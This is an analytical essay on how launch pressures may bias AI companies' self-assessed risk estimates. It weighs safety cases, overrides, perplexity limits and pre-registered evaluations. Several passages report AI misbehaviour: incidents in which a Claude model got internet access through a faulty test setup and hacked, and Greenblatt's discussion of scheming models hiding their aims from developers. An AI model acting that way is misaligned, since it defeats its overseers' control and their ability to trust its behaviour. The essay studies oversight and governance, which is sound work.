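Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because, according to Karnofsky, it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from its models was low. It had no proof that they were dangerous, and more than nine months later, after considerable effort that included a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company determined to read ambiguous evidence in its own favour would have waited, because the filters annoyed customers when they blocked harmless requests and took work from many teams to run.

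But Karnofsky described these safeguards as an ambitious goal that turned out to be achievable. He felt the enormous pressure instead over thresholds whose requirements he thought the company couldn't meet without a pause. The May 14 revision had also made the security standard easier to meet. So the episode shows that Anthropic resolved doubt cautiously when the required safeguards were achievable. It is much weaker evidence about what the company would have done if caution had meant stopping work for a year.

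In August 2026, Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", which also went against its interest. It did so even though it wrote, in a passage of the risk report that Constantin quotes, that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". The change was prompted by cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic first disclosed on July 30, two weeks after the report's coverage date. Its policy allows a risk report to include later information but doesn't require it to be complete, so Anthropic could have tried to leave the incidents for the next report. However, they were already public when the report came out, and omitting them would have looked very bad.

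The higher rating also had few consequences for Anthropic. Under the policy, "low" has no worse consequences than "very low", and according to Axios the company had no plans to release Model 2, its strongest model at the time. An upward revision would be better evidence of independence if it had blocked a launch. This one still counts against the idea that Anthropic always picks the most favourable word it can defend, because by its own account it could have defended a more favourable one.

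Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how an estimate can be too favourable without anyone deliberately skewing it. In August, staff gathering test transcripts for METR noticed a set that Anthropic had missed when it found the first three hacking incidents. The set contained a fourth incident, which dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. When Anthropic published its sabotage report on that model in February, with a rating of "very low but not negligible", its logs already contained a relevant incident that nobody had noticed.

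Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for review by a Claude model, which found no other cases as serious. In all four incidents, the testers had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had connected it to the internet.

Anthropic described the incidents more favorably elsewhere. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints by the critic Nathan Calvin, including one about a letter to Congress in which Anthropic attributed the incidents to the faulty setup "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later walked the letter back, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that it could have been handled better. The setup was faulty, but Anthropic still thought the incidents were enough reason to raise its own risk rating.

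Amodei answered Calvin with a list of safety steps that had cost the company money, including strict biological filters and a delay to Mythos. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial but thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. A costly delay is evidence that the company will sometimes act on a risk. We can infer less from it about harder cases, where the evidence is ambiguous and nobody outside the company would notice if the estimate were one grade lower.

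### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The known episodes at other companies mostly concern the timing of tests and reports. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o, released that May, into about a week and had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. Testers in that position know which result the company is hoping for and have little time to investigate an unexpected one.

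OpenAI made a decision much like Anthropic's activation of ASL-3. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as highly capable in biology and switched on the corresponding safeguards. It did so without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Like Anthropic, it could take the precaution and still launch.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card only weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and its model card in August. The companies may have finished their assessments before the launches and been slow to publish them, but a reader can't tell how much of the argument was written after the launch, when the author knew which conclusion would embarrass the company.

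METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of the danger from misaligned AI agents that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, but xAI did not. METR used the same window for all four companies, from February 16 to March 16, 2026, which is unlikely to have suited everyone's launch schedule. A company that picks the coverage date of its own report has more freedom to suit its schedule.

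Governments have begun to influence launch dates too. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 2026, after a preview limited to "trusted partners". The US government had requested that limit to allow time for capability assessments, and had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cyber abilities. A company gains less from a favourable risk estimate if someone else can still delay the release.

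## What a risk estimate should trigger

A company's own rules also affect how much it gains from a favourable estimate. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy tied certain findings to a pause. Now the company publishes its findings in a report, and two executives usually decide what to do about them. People who fear the same catastrophes disagree about whether this change makes the estimates more honest, and whether an honest estimate is worth much if the launch goes ahead anyway.

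### The argument for loosening the tie

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, points out that under the old policy a single finding could have stopped Anthropic's work for years. He also thinks that a pause by one company would do little good. Some rivals are close behind and would treat it as an opportunity. Governments probably wouldn't take it as a warning, because a company may become unable to show that its risk is low long before anyone can show that the risk is high. A company that paused in this "grey zone", as he calls it, would seem to be raising a false alarm.

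If both premises are right, the old policy put pressure even on estimators who didn't care about money. An estimator who cared only about safety, and thought that pausing alone would let a more reckless company take the lead, also had a reason to find that the model was below the threshold.

Karnofsky expects people to be more candid once the consequence is gone. Unlike a safety case, a risk report only has to "characterize the current level of risk, whatever it is". Finally, he assumes that candid reports will do some good, because outsiders can compare them and staff have to justify what they do. He has seen some of this at Anthropic. After the company published an account of its ASL-3 safeguards, colleagues considering a change to the filters often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the next update.

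GovAI compared three options for Anthropic. Anthropic could keep its promise to pause and follow through, which the company believed would leave it unable to do safety research at the frontier. It could keep the promise but use an escape clause that applied when a competitor was being less careful, which would give it a reason to argue that its own added risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. GovAI preferred the third option, partly because GovAI had already thought that a pause was unlikely.

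There is little evidence yet on whether the estimates have become more honest. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August 2026, when doing so had little downside for the company. But METR found that the first report under the new policy did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. Staff had prepared much of that report while the old policy still applied, so it is a poor test of either policy.

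### What the critics reply

In his blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that a report is more likely to be honest and complete if it can't block anything, but he objects that nothing else blocks a launch either. He says the new policy has no gate that a model must pass before release, and that it calls for strong arguments without specifying who decides whether an argument is strong. If a company only has to convince itself, he writes, "you can always do that if it's sufficiently important to you". He also worries that Anthropic will stop maintaining the practical ability to pause.

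When the estimate no longer decides whether to launch, the pressure to launch can shift to the judgment of whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Suppose the company in the invented example honestly publishes its estimate of 1 in 1,000, ten times its old limit, but launches anyway. It argues that the revenue will pay for safety research that reduces the danger from everyone's AI by 1 in 500. That figure can't be tested, and it is easier to inflate than any of the four factors. This is still better in one respect, because readers can see the 1 in 1,000 estimate and argue about whether the benefits justify the risk.

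Other critics say the old rule never bound Anthropic, because the company could rewrite it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was a commitment they could not back out of. Mowshowitz's companion post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), quotes an exchange in which Evan Hubinger of Anthropic told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Hubinger later said he had meant only that the policy stated the conditions clearly, not that the company would never change them. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wants people to hold the company accountable for breaking a promise.

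If Anthropic could drop the rule whenever it liked, the rule should not have put much pressure on anyone's estimates. But Karnofsky says changing it was hard. He began pushing for the new version in February 2025 and needed a year. A rule that is slow to change but not permanent may put pressure on estimators for as long as it lasts, and the company may still replace it before it can stop a launch. The old policy did do some good where Anthropic could meet its requirements, though. Karnofsky believes the company wouldn't have made its filters nearly as hard to get round without something like it.

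According to Mowshowitz, the threat of public anger enforced the company's old commitments. The new goals are openly subject to change, so missing one should provoke less anger. Chris Painter of METR worries about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. Crossing a fixed threshold at least sets off an alarm, even if the company then decides to go ahead.

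A commenter, aysja, whose point Mowshowitz relays, accepts Karnofsky's account of the pressure but concludes that a company's experiment in governing itself has failed if it can't trust itself to measure abilities accurately when the result might force a pause. Karnofsky agrees that society can't leave the matter to the companies. They differ mainly over what a company should promise while no one else is making the decision.

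### Safety cases against risk reports

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also came to favour risk analysis over safety cases, but for a more pessimistic reason. While the old policy was in force, he considered what it would take for a company to show that its chance of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, was below 0.25 percent over its whole lifetime. He thought there was less than a 20 percent chance that companies would manage this if, within four years, they built AI that outperforms top human experts.

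One obstacle is *scheming*, in which an AI hides its aims while working against its developers. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 15 percent chance that the evidence would look good enough to lower his probability of scheming to around 3 percent. Even then, the company would have to show that its other safeguards reduced the danger about twelvefold.

Greenblatt didn't expect any company to stop because it couldn't make this case, and he thought the more responsible ones probably shouldn't. But if a company will go ahead either way, a reassuring test result goes into its safety case, while an alarming one doesn't change what anybody does. He would rather see people work on tests that could produce clear evidence of danger or help developers choose between safeguards. In the invented example, a team writing a safety case needs reasons to halve the factors, while a team writing a risk report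 can equally use reasons to double them.

The best argument for safety cases is that they put the burden of proof on the developer. Suppose the invented company's estimators can only narrow a group's chance of getting past the safeguards to between 0.01 and 0.4. With the other three original factors, the risk is then between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 500. A safety case would fail because the team can't rule out the upper end, whereas the company could publish the whole range in a risk report and still launch.

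Anthropic still recommends that governments require "a strong argument" from every developer of highly capable models. Karnofsky compares this to US drug regulation, where a company has to make its case to an agency. So he doesn't object to safety cases when somebody else can reject them. Mowshowitz asks whether even people who trust Anthropic to judge its own arguments would trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI to judge theirs. A safety case is much more useful if an outsider can reject it. When the developer is the only judge, a report in which it can admit that the risk is high is probably more informative than a safety case.

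### What shading a factor would earn

A company can choose a consequence between an automatic pause and none at all. Suppose waiting for better safeguards would cost the invented company $100 million. Its honest risk estimate is 1 in 1,000, and halving all four factors one after another lowers it to 1 in 16,000. The table shows what the company would gain from these changes under four rules.

| Rule | Halving the first factor | Halving the fourth factor | Halving all four |
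|---|---|---|---|
| No launch above 1 in 10,000 | nothing | $100 million | $100 million |
| $25 million of extra safeguards for each doubling above 1 in 16,000 | $25 million | $25 million | $100 million |
| Launch above 1 in 10,000 only with a signed override, which costs $10 million in bad publicity | nothing | $10 million | $10 million |
| Report with no consequences | nothing | nothing | nothing |

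Under the hard limit, the first three changes have no value on their own, because they only bring the estimate down to 1 in 8,000, which is still above the limit. The fourth change brings the estimate under the limit, so it is worth the full $100 million. A team is therefore most tempted to adjust its estimate when it is already close to the limit and needs to change only one number.

Graduated consequences remove that jump. A company could limit a model to selected customers at one level of risk and to its own staff at a higher one. But the company would still gain as much as before by shading all four factors, and it would now gain something by shading just one. Bank capital rules are similarly graduated, and banks still understated their risks. The better argument for graduated consequences is that they reward real improvements. Under the hard limit, a company gets nothing for making its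 model four times safer if the risk is still 1 in 4,000. Karnofsky saw something similar at Anthropic, where the next level of security seemed so far out of reach that the company could either try long shots or make small improvements and hope the requirement wouldn't apply soon. He thinks targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable, as a runner does better by chasing a personal record than a world record.

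A written override lets executives launch when the risk estimate is above the limit, if they sign a statement giving the estimators' figure, the limit and the reason for going ahead. There is then much less reason to shade the estimate downward, because the company can launch without doing so. METR's original 2023 proposal for scaling policies included a similar rule, under which a company that kept going because its rivals were reckless would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the exception and that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic's old escape clause, quoted in Mowshowitz's post, would have required the company to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, and make a serious case to the US government for regulation.

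Anthropic rewrote the policy instead of invoking the clause. Karnofsky doubted that invoking it would have alarmed anybody, and feared that doing so would teach other developers to drop their commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. That is a real danger with overrides, because if executives sign one for every launch, the overrides will soon stop attracting bad publicity. But anyone can count signed overrides, which isn't possible with estimates that someone has quietly shaded. Overrides also require a definite limit, because without one a company has nothing to override and a reader can't tell whether a risk rated "low" was too high.

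An override makes estimates more honest, but it may also let more dangerous models through. Suppose that half of all teams would resist the pressure under a hard limit, and that a delayed launch brings the risk down to 1 in 10,000. The average risk is then

$$0.5 \times 0.001 + 0.5 \times 0.0001 = 0.00055$$

or about 1 in 1,800. If executives would refuse to sign an override only a fifth of the time, the average risk with overrides is about 1 in 1,200. The hard limit is safer in this case, even though half of the published estimates are far too low. If executives refused more often than estimators resisted, the override would be safer as well as more honest. Nobody has measured either rate at an AI company. Karnofsky's doubt that any leading company would pause for long on the strength of its own policy suggests that both could be low.

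The last row of the table is too optimistic. Customers, investors and regulators also read risk reports, so an alarming one can hurt the company even if company policy attaches no consequence to it. Removing the formal trigger reduces what the company gains by shading its estimates, but doesn't eliminate it.

### Who decides, and when the board must agree

None of these rules determines who makes the estimate. If the people who want the launch also choose the factors, they benefit from understating them. A company can give the two jobs to different people, so that the estimator gains nothing by halving a factor and the executive who would benefit can't change it. A hard limit undermines this separation, because whoever decides that a factor is 0.1 and not 0.2 may in effect be deciding on the launch. The separation works better if the executives still have a real decision to make, as they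 do with an override.

Even when different people estimate the risk and decide whether to launch, executives can influence the estimate by choosing an estimator who is likely to agree with them, or by sending drafts back until they get a number they like. The company could require requests for changes to be in writing and attach the first estimate to the final one. Separating the estimator's pay from the launch decision isn't enough, because flat-fee advisers in the experiment by Moore and colleagues still favoured their clients. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI fully separates the two jobs. Anthropic's two decision-makers also approve the assessment, and OpenAI's advisory group consists of company leaders.

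Comparisons with competitors give a team another factor it can bias in its favor. Suppose the invented company argues that nine-tenths of the groups that might misuse its model could do equally well with a rival's. Its added risk then falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, which just meets the limit, though the company has learned nothing new about its own model. Two companies with equally capable and equally protected models could each correctly argue that withdrawing its own would make almost no difference, even if withdrawing both would largely eliminate the risk.

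Anthropic requires the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve a report when this argument plays a major role. The rule makes the argument less convenient, but it doesn't change what the company gains from a launch. A team that wants to avoid the extra approval could skew its assessment of the original four factors instead, or say the comparison played only a minor role. Mowshowitz would require the board and the Trust to approve any substantial increase in abilities, and would also give some technical staff a veto. GovAI suggests board approval above a certain level of ability. Under either rule, a team would have less reason to relabel the argument, though under GovAI's version the company could still skew its estimate of the model's ability.

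### Limits based on a measurement

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a trigger that doesn't depend on a risk estimate. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for comparing models by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads *N* pieces of text, and *p* is the probability it gave to each piece that actually came next. Then

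$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. Developers measure the loss after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text.

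Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. According to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be, but OpenAI published its models' losses. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and the most recent models are below 0.8. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

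A limit that applied to all companies would address one of Karnofsky's premises, that a company loses a great deal by stopping. It loses so much partly because its rivals continue. If they had to stop at the same point, the company would have less to gain from a favourable finding.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three problems with using it as a limit. The first is that loss doesn't capture the effects of *reinforcement learning*, the later stage of training in which models learn from rewards to do tasks such as solving problems and writing code. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, he pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score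 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so the limit would have stopped the weaker model first.

Kaplan also objected that a company could easily game the measure. It could avoid the limit by adjusting its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. Third, he worried that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning environments contributed to some of its recent incidents.

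In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) acknowledge that companies could game a perplexity limit, since it must be possible to build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly and so have high perplexity. But they think perplexity is harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, because it is a concrete measurement. They think a simple perplexity limit would be good, but not as good as some other ways of slowing AI development.

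Ordinary backward fitting can be sincere, but it is hard to imagine engineers gaming the loss by accident, for example by spoiling a model's predictions of the letter Z. Their instructions and code would also leave evidence. A measured limit could therefore turn some sincere self-deception into deliberate cheating, which investigators have a better chance of proving. That advantage is smaller if companies can choose between several defensible ways of measuring the loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that scores also depend on the training data and on how a model divides text into pieces, which makes them difficult to compare between companies.

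Kaplan also suggests tracking models' abilities once all their training is complete, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to the dangers, but at least one of them leaves more room for judgment, as the wide variation in METR's results on Anthropic's rate of improvement suggests. Pachocki's proposal has a similar weakness, because someone must decide when companies understand and monitor their models well enough to pass a limit. Unless the companies define that milestone as precisely as the loss, the people who judge whether a company has reached it will face the pressure to launch.

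## Pre-registration of methods and thresholds

A company can *pre-register* many of these judgments by recording its method, measures and decision rule, with a time stamp, before anyone knows the results. It can still change them later, but readers can tell which choices it made in advance and which it made after a model scored badly.

### What the plan contains

The table shows what the company in the invented example could record before it estimates the risk of a biological attack.

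| Part of the plan | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Threat model | Attacks by outside groups over one year, plus a list of omitted threats with reasons |
| Factors | The same four as before, with the groups to count and the past attacks to learn from |
| Tests | A laboratory trial with novices, and an attempt by hired testers to get past the safeguards |
| Elicitation effort | Ten attempts per task with the best available tools, and 200 hours per tester |
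| Conversion rule | How each test score becomes a factor, for example that a 20 percent success rate against the safeguards means 0.2 |
| Threshold | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Stopping rule | Testing ends when the hours run out, whatever the results |

The most important thing to pre-register is the rule for converting test results into the factors in the risk estimate. Without it, a team can run every test as planned and still choose the factors afterwards. If novices using the model get stuck on practical steps, one estimator could set the factor at 0.1 and another at 0.05, and nobody has the data to tell which is right. Registering the rule at least makes the team choose before it knows which figure would permit the launch.

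Small decisions can also change a score a lot. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 dangerous questions and answers 30 of the other 60 correctly. It scores 30 percent if the team counts refusals as failures and 50 percent if it leaves them out. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), which offers researchers a template, requires them to decide in advance how to score refusals. It also covers the history of pilot tests. If a researcher tried fifteen versions of a prompt before registering one, readers should know about the other fourteen, though trying them wasn't necessarily wrong.

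*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting scheme for AI tests, adds a check of the questions and scoring code before the test is run. This helps because looking for bugs only after an alarming result can bias the results toward safety. Before the run, the team can't know whether fixing a bug will make the model look safer or more dangerous.

### When to register, and where

Pre-registration works in medicine because the patients' results don't exist yet when the plan is registered. But anyone with access to an AI model can run it as often as they like, so a team could try out a plan in private and register it only if the result was convenient. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers finalize their method using current models, register it, and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards.

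Thomas and colleagues tried this with 11 analysis set-ups on 20 models from four companies. In one task, the models judged whether a human or an AI had written peer reviews from 2020. The true share of AI reviews was presumably zero, since chatbots weren't yet widely available, so they counted any set-up that found at least 3 percent as producing a false result. When a set-up produced a false result on one model, it did not produce one on the next model 73.9 percent of the time.

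The figure for their other task was 72.7 percent, but chance could explain most of it. In this task, models judged on which of two days a person had eaten fewer calories, and a set-up produced a false result if it picked the second day at least 53 percent of the time. With 100 comparisons, coin flips would reach 53 percent about 31 percent of the time, so about 69 percent of the false results would disappear on the next model even if nobody had tuned anything. Pre-registration protects against lucky results as well as tuned ones, but this task provides little evidence about tuning.

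The team also registered its own experiment in March 2026. Seven set-ups had produced a false result on the previous model, but six of them did not on the first eligible model released afterwards.

An AI company could use its current model to settle its plan, then deposit the plan before it finishes training the next model. It should expect somewhat less protection than these averages, because successive models from one company are probably more alike. When Thomas and colleagues looked at one company's models at a time, they could guarantee only that at least half of the false results would disappear. The company would also have to specify which version of the new model counts, precisely enough for an outsider to identify it. Otherwise the company could test several versions and call the best-scoring one the launch candidate.

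Thomas and colleagues used AsPredicted, a public website for pre-registered plans. An AI company may not want to publish a detailed plan for testing a model's knowledge of biological weapons. It could instead give the plan to an outside body and publish a *hash*, a short string of characters computed from the document. Anyone who later reads the plan can recompute the string and confirm that nobody has altered the text. But a company could deposit several plans and reveal only the convenient one, so the outside body should publish how many it holds.

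That body could be a government agency. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that researchers doing high-risk AI work register their plans with a verification authority. The proposal is meant to enforce limits on research, but one of its benefits also applies to safety cases, which is that someone who has to register a plan can't easily claim later to have broken the rules by accident.

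The company then needs to log departures from the plan. Each entry should give the date, the reason, who asked for the change, which results that person had already seen, and the risk estimate with and without the change. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, reviewed twelve companies' safety policies and found that some commitments had become weaker without clear justification. They point out that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weaker promise. Anthropic already keeps such a log for its scaling policy.

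### The invented estimate with a registered plan

In the invented example, the team made four changes that lowered its estimate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 16,000. Three of them would have departed from a registered plan, because the team would already have fixed which groups to count, how to turn the trial with novices into a factor, and which past attacks to learn from.

The new filter is a legitimate change, because the company really did improve its safeguards. The hired testers would get another 200 hours each to attack it. If they succeeded half as often as before, the second factor would fall from 0.2 to 0.1 and the estimate would be

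$$0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.0005$$

or 1 in 2,000, which is still five times the limit.

But the team could have written a favourable plan from the start. If it guessed from the previous model that the estimate would come out too high, it could have registered only groups with laboratory training and a generous conversion rule. The log would then contain no suspicious late changes, and the estimate might look more trustworthy than it was. The company could also leave out rogue employees, though it would have to list them as an omitted threat.

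A plan registered in advance is harder to fit to a launch decision than an estimate is, because the team has to predict the results. In the tests by Thomas and colleagues, pre-registration still removed at least 60 percent of false results when a dishonest researcher chose strategically which set-up to register. Critics also have more time to object to a plan than to a report published on launch day.

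### Heart trials and registered reports

The best-known evidence that pre-registration changes results comes from medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had registered its outcomes before publication, and 17 of them (57 percent) found a significant benefit on their main measure. All 25 trials published from 2000 onwards had registered theirs, and only 2 (8 percent) found a significant benefit.

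Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration caused the drop. Their study was not an experiment, and much else changed around 2000. Ordinary care for heart patients kept improving, which made it harder for a new treatment to show an extra benefit, and the institute became more directly involved in running the trials. Also, 12 of the 25 later trials on their list began before 1997, when Congress passed the law that created the registry. Those trials can't have registered there before they started, though they may have registered before anyone knew the results.

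Twelve of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to choose their main measure after seeing the results, they might have reported success in almost half of these trials. An AI company that runs a dozen tests and then decides which one matters has the same freedom.

Psychologists have tried a stricter procedure called the *registered report*. Reviewers assess the methods and planned analyses before the researchers collect any data, and then assess the full study (*Registered Reports Guidelines*). The journal agrees in advance to publish the study whatever it finds, provided that the researchers follow the plan. In a 2021 comparison by Scheel and colleagues, 96 percent of standard psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44 percent of registered reports (cited in O'Mahony,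 2023, *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*).

Scheel and colleagues found their standard papers by searching for a phrase about testing hypotheses, and didn't match them to the registered reports by journal or topic. O'Mahony matched each of 170 registered reports with two standard papers from the same journal and period, on topics and designs as similar as possible. On average, the registered reports fully or partly supported 46 percent of their hypotheses, compared with 78 percent for the standard papers. This gap of 32 percentage points is smaller than the 52 points in the earlier comparison, but still large. Some of the difference between the two studies may be because O'Mahony counted every hypothesis, while Scheel and colleagues counted only the first.

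Even comparisons of matched papers don't isolate the effect of pre-registration. Researchers may choose registered reports for ideas they are less sure of. The journal's promise to publish also removes an important reason to want a positive result. In psychology, pre-registration without that promise or an advance review seems to have much less effect. In a comparison of 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 similar studies, the share of positive results was 69 percent with pre-registration and 68 percent without.

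A company that files a plan nobody reviews shouldn't expect its estimates to change much. The process would be closer to a registered report if outsiders reviewed the plan before testing and the company promised to publish the results whatever they were. But the company may still lose a launch over bad results, so it can't copy the most useful part of a registered report, which is that a psychologist's reward, publication, doesn't depend on the results.

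### When researchers don't follow the plan

Researchers often depart from registered plans without saying so. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared the outcomes each paper reported with those specified before the trial, and accepted any change the paper declared. They found at least one undeclared discrepancy in 58 trials (87 percent).

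Many of these were minor, but 13 trials left out a main outcome. The papers also contained 365 outcomes, more than five per trial, that the researchers hadn't specified in advance and didn't flag as new. This practice, called *outcome switching*, defeats the purpose of registration, because a reader who sees that a trial was registered will assume its results are the planned ones.

Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journals about all 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two of the five journals rejected every one, even though all five had endorsed the reporting standard. The letters dealt only with matters of fact, and the team later learned of just two mistakes among the 756 discrepancies it had identified. Goldacre and colleagues also added two measures to their own study after writing its protocol, and they disclosed this in the paper.

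Checking a trial took between one and seven hours. Risk reports are longer and more technical, but each company publishes only a few a year, so an outsider could probably compare each report with its plan within days. The company should name that person in advance and let them publish the comparison without its permission, so that the company can't block it the way the medical journals could reject the letters.

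### A registered trial of AI help in biology

Researchers have already used pre-registration to study whether chatbots help novices with dangerous laboratory work, a question that many AI risk estimates depend on. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that model the steps for producing a virus. The researchers randomly gave half of them the internet alone, and the other half the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the usual safety filters.

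The main registered measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). But among people who attended nearly every session, 80 percent of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63 percent of those without it, a significant difference. In a further analysis devised after seeing the results, the researchers estimated the benefit of AI on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. These results could support either a reassuring or an alarming headline, but because Hong and colleagues had registered the main measure, readers can see which result they had planned to rely on.

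They also changed some of their success criteria. After the trial ended, for example, they cut the quantity of virus that counted as a success to a fifth of the original target, which was unrealistic with the materials supplied. They declared the change, and they made it before anyone analysing the data knew which participants had used AI, so they couldn't have chosen it to favour one group.

The trial also shows how a registered rule can go wrong. Hong and colleagues expected about 19 percent of people without AI and 40 percent of people with it to finish the core tasks. So few finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If a company had registered the rule that no significant difference means no added risk, it would have had to treat the models as harmless on very weak evidence. A better rule would use the top of the plausible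 range, 2.62 in this case, until a larger trial narrows it.

The choice of test can matter more than the rule. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (range 2.63 to 6.87) on biology problems done at a computer. On three of the four problem sets that allowed a comparison, novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet. These results don't contradict the laboratory trial, which measured something different, but a company that could foresee both results would have a reason to register only the laboratory trial. Its plan should include both kinds of test, or explain before testing why one is irrelevant.

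### Why Anthropic dropped prespecified tests

Anthropic specified its tests in advance until October 2024. Since then it has relied on a broader argument, which at first was that a model was far enough from a capability threshold. Anthropic explained in its changelog that predefined tests might miss new risks or be too cautious. It also said its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance.

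The same update removed from the testing method a requirement to use 1 percent of compute for elicitation and a sixfold safety margin between current models and a threshold. Anthropic replaced them with a requirement to match the effort it expected from attackers and an informal estimate of how models would improve. It argued that specific methods go out of date and that nobody yet knew how large the margin should be. That may well be right, but it is easier for an outsider to check whether a company used 1 percent of compute than whether it tried as hard as an attacker would.

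Anthropic's current policy still says that the company can't specify in much detail beforehand which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The company's clearest tests have saturated, which supports part of this argument.

The risk that registered tests will miss something new is mainly a reason not to fix tests in a policy that lasts for years. A company could register a new plan for each major model a few months before release, using the best tests available at the time. The board wouldn't need to approve every question. The company can also add tests to catch something new without dropping the ones it has registered.

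The complaint about excessive caution is harder to answer. In the October 2024 update, Anthropic also decided that the level of autonomous replication and adaptation it had first considered did not require stronger safeguards. It turned that threshold into a "checkpoint" for further testing. If Anthropic was right, keeping the old threshold would have wasted a lot of effort. But a team whose model has just failed a test is likely to think the test is too strict, whether or not it is.

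Pre-registration also takes time. *Reproducibility* (2025) argues for pre-registering AI research but acknowledges that it can make projects longer and more stressful, although researchers who use it recommend it overall. A few extra weeks could be very expensive for a company about to launch a model, which is another reason to write the plan while the model is still in training.

### Rules for late changes

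A company can register a test along with its plan for replacing it. For example, it could retire the test once two successive models score above 90 percent, and choose the replacement before the next model exists. The template by Thomas and colleagues includes similar provisions, such as what to do when a model gives too many unusable answers or a new model family appears. The plan won't cover every situation, but the company would need to improvise less often.

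When a company switches tests, it should run the old and new tests on the same model. Suppose the old test put the third factor in the previous model's risk estimate at 0.1, and the new test puts it at 0.02. The switch alone has then cut the risk estimate fivefold, before anyone has tested the new model. The company might have a good explanation, but it would have to give one. Running both tests takes little effort when a computer does the scoring, but a lot when the test is an eight-week laboratory trial. If the old test has saturated, the company can compare the two on an older model that the old test could still measure.

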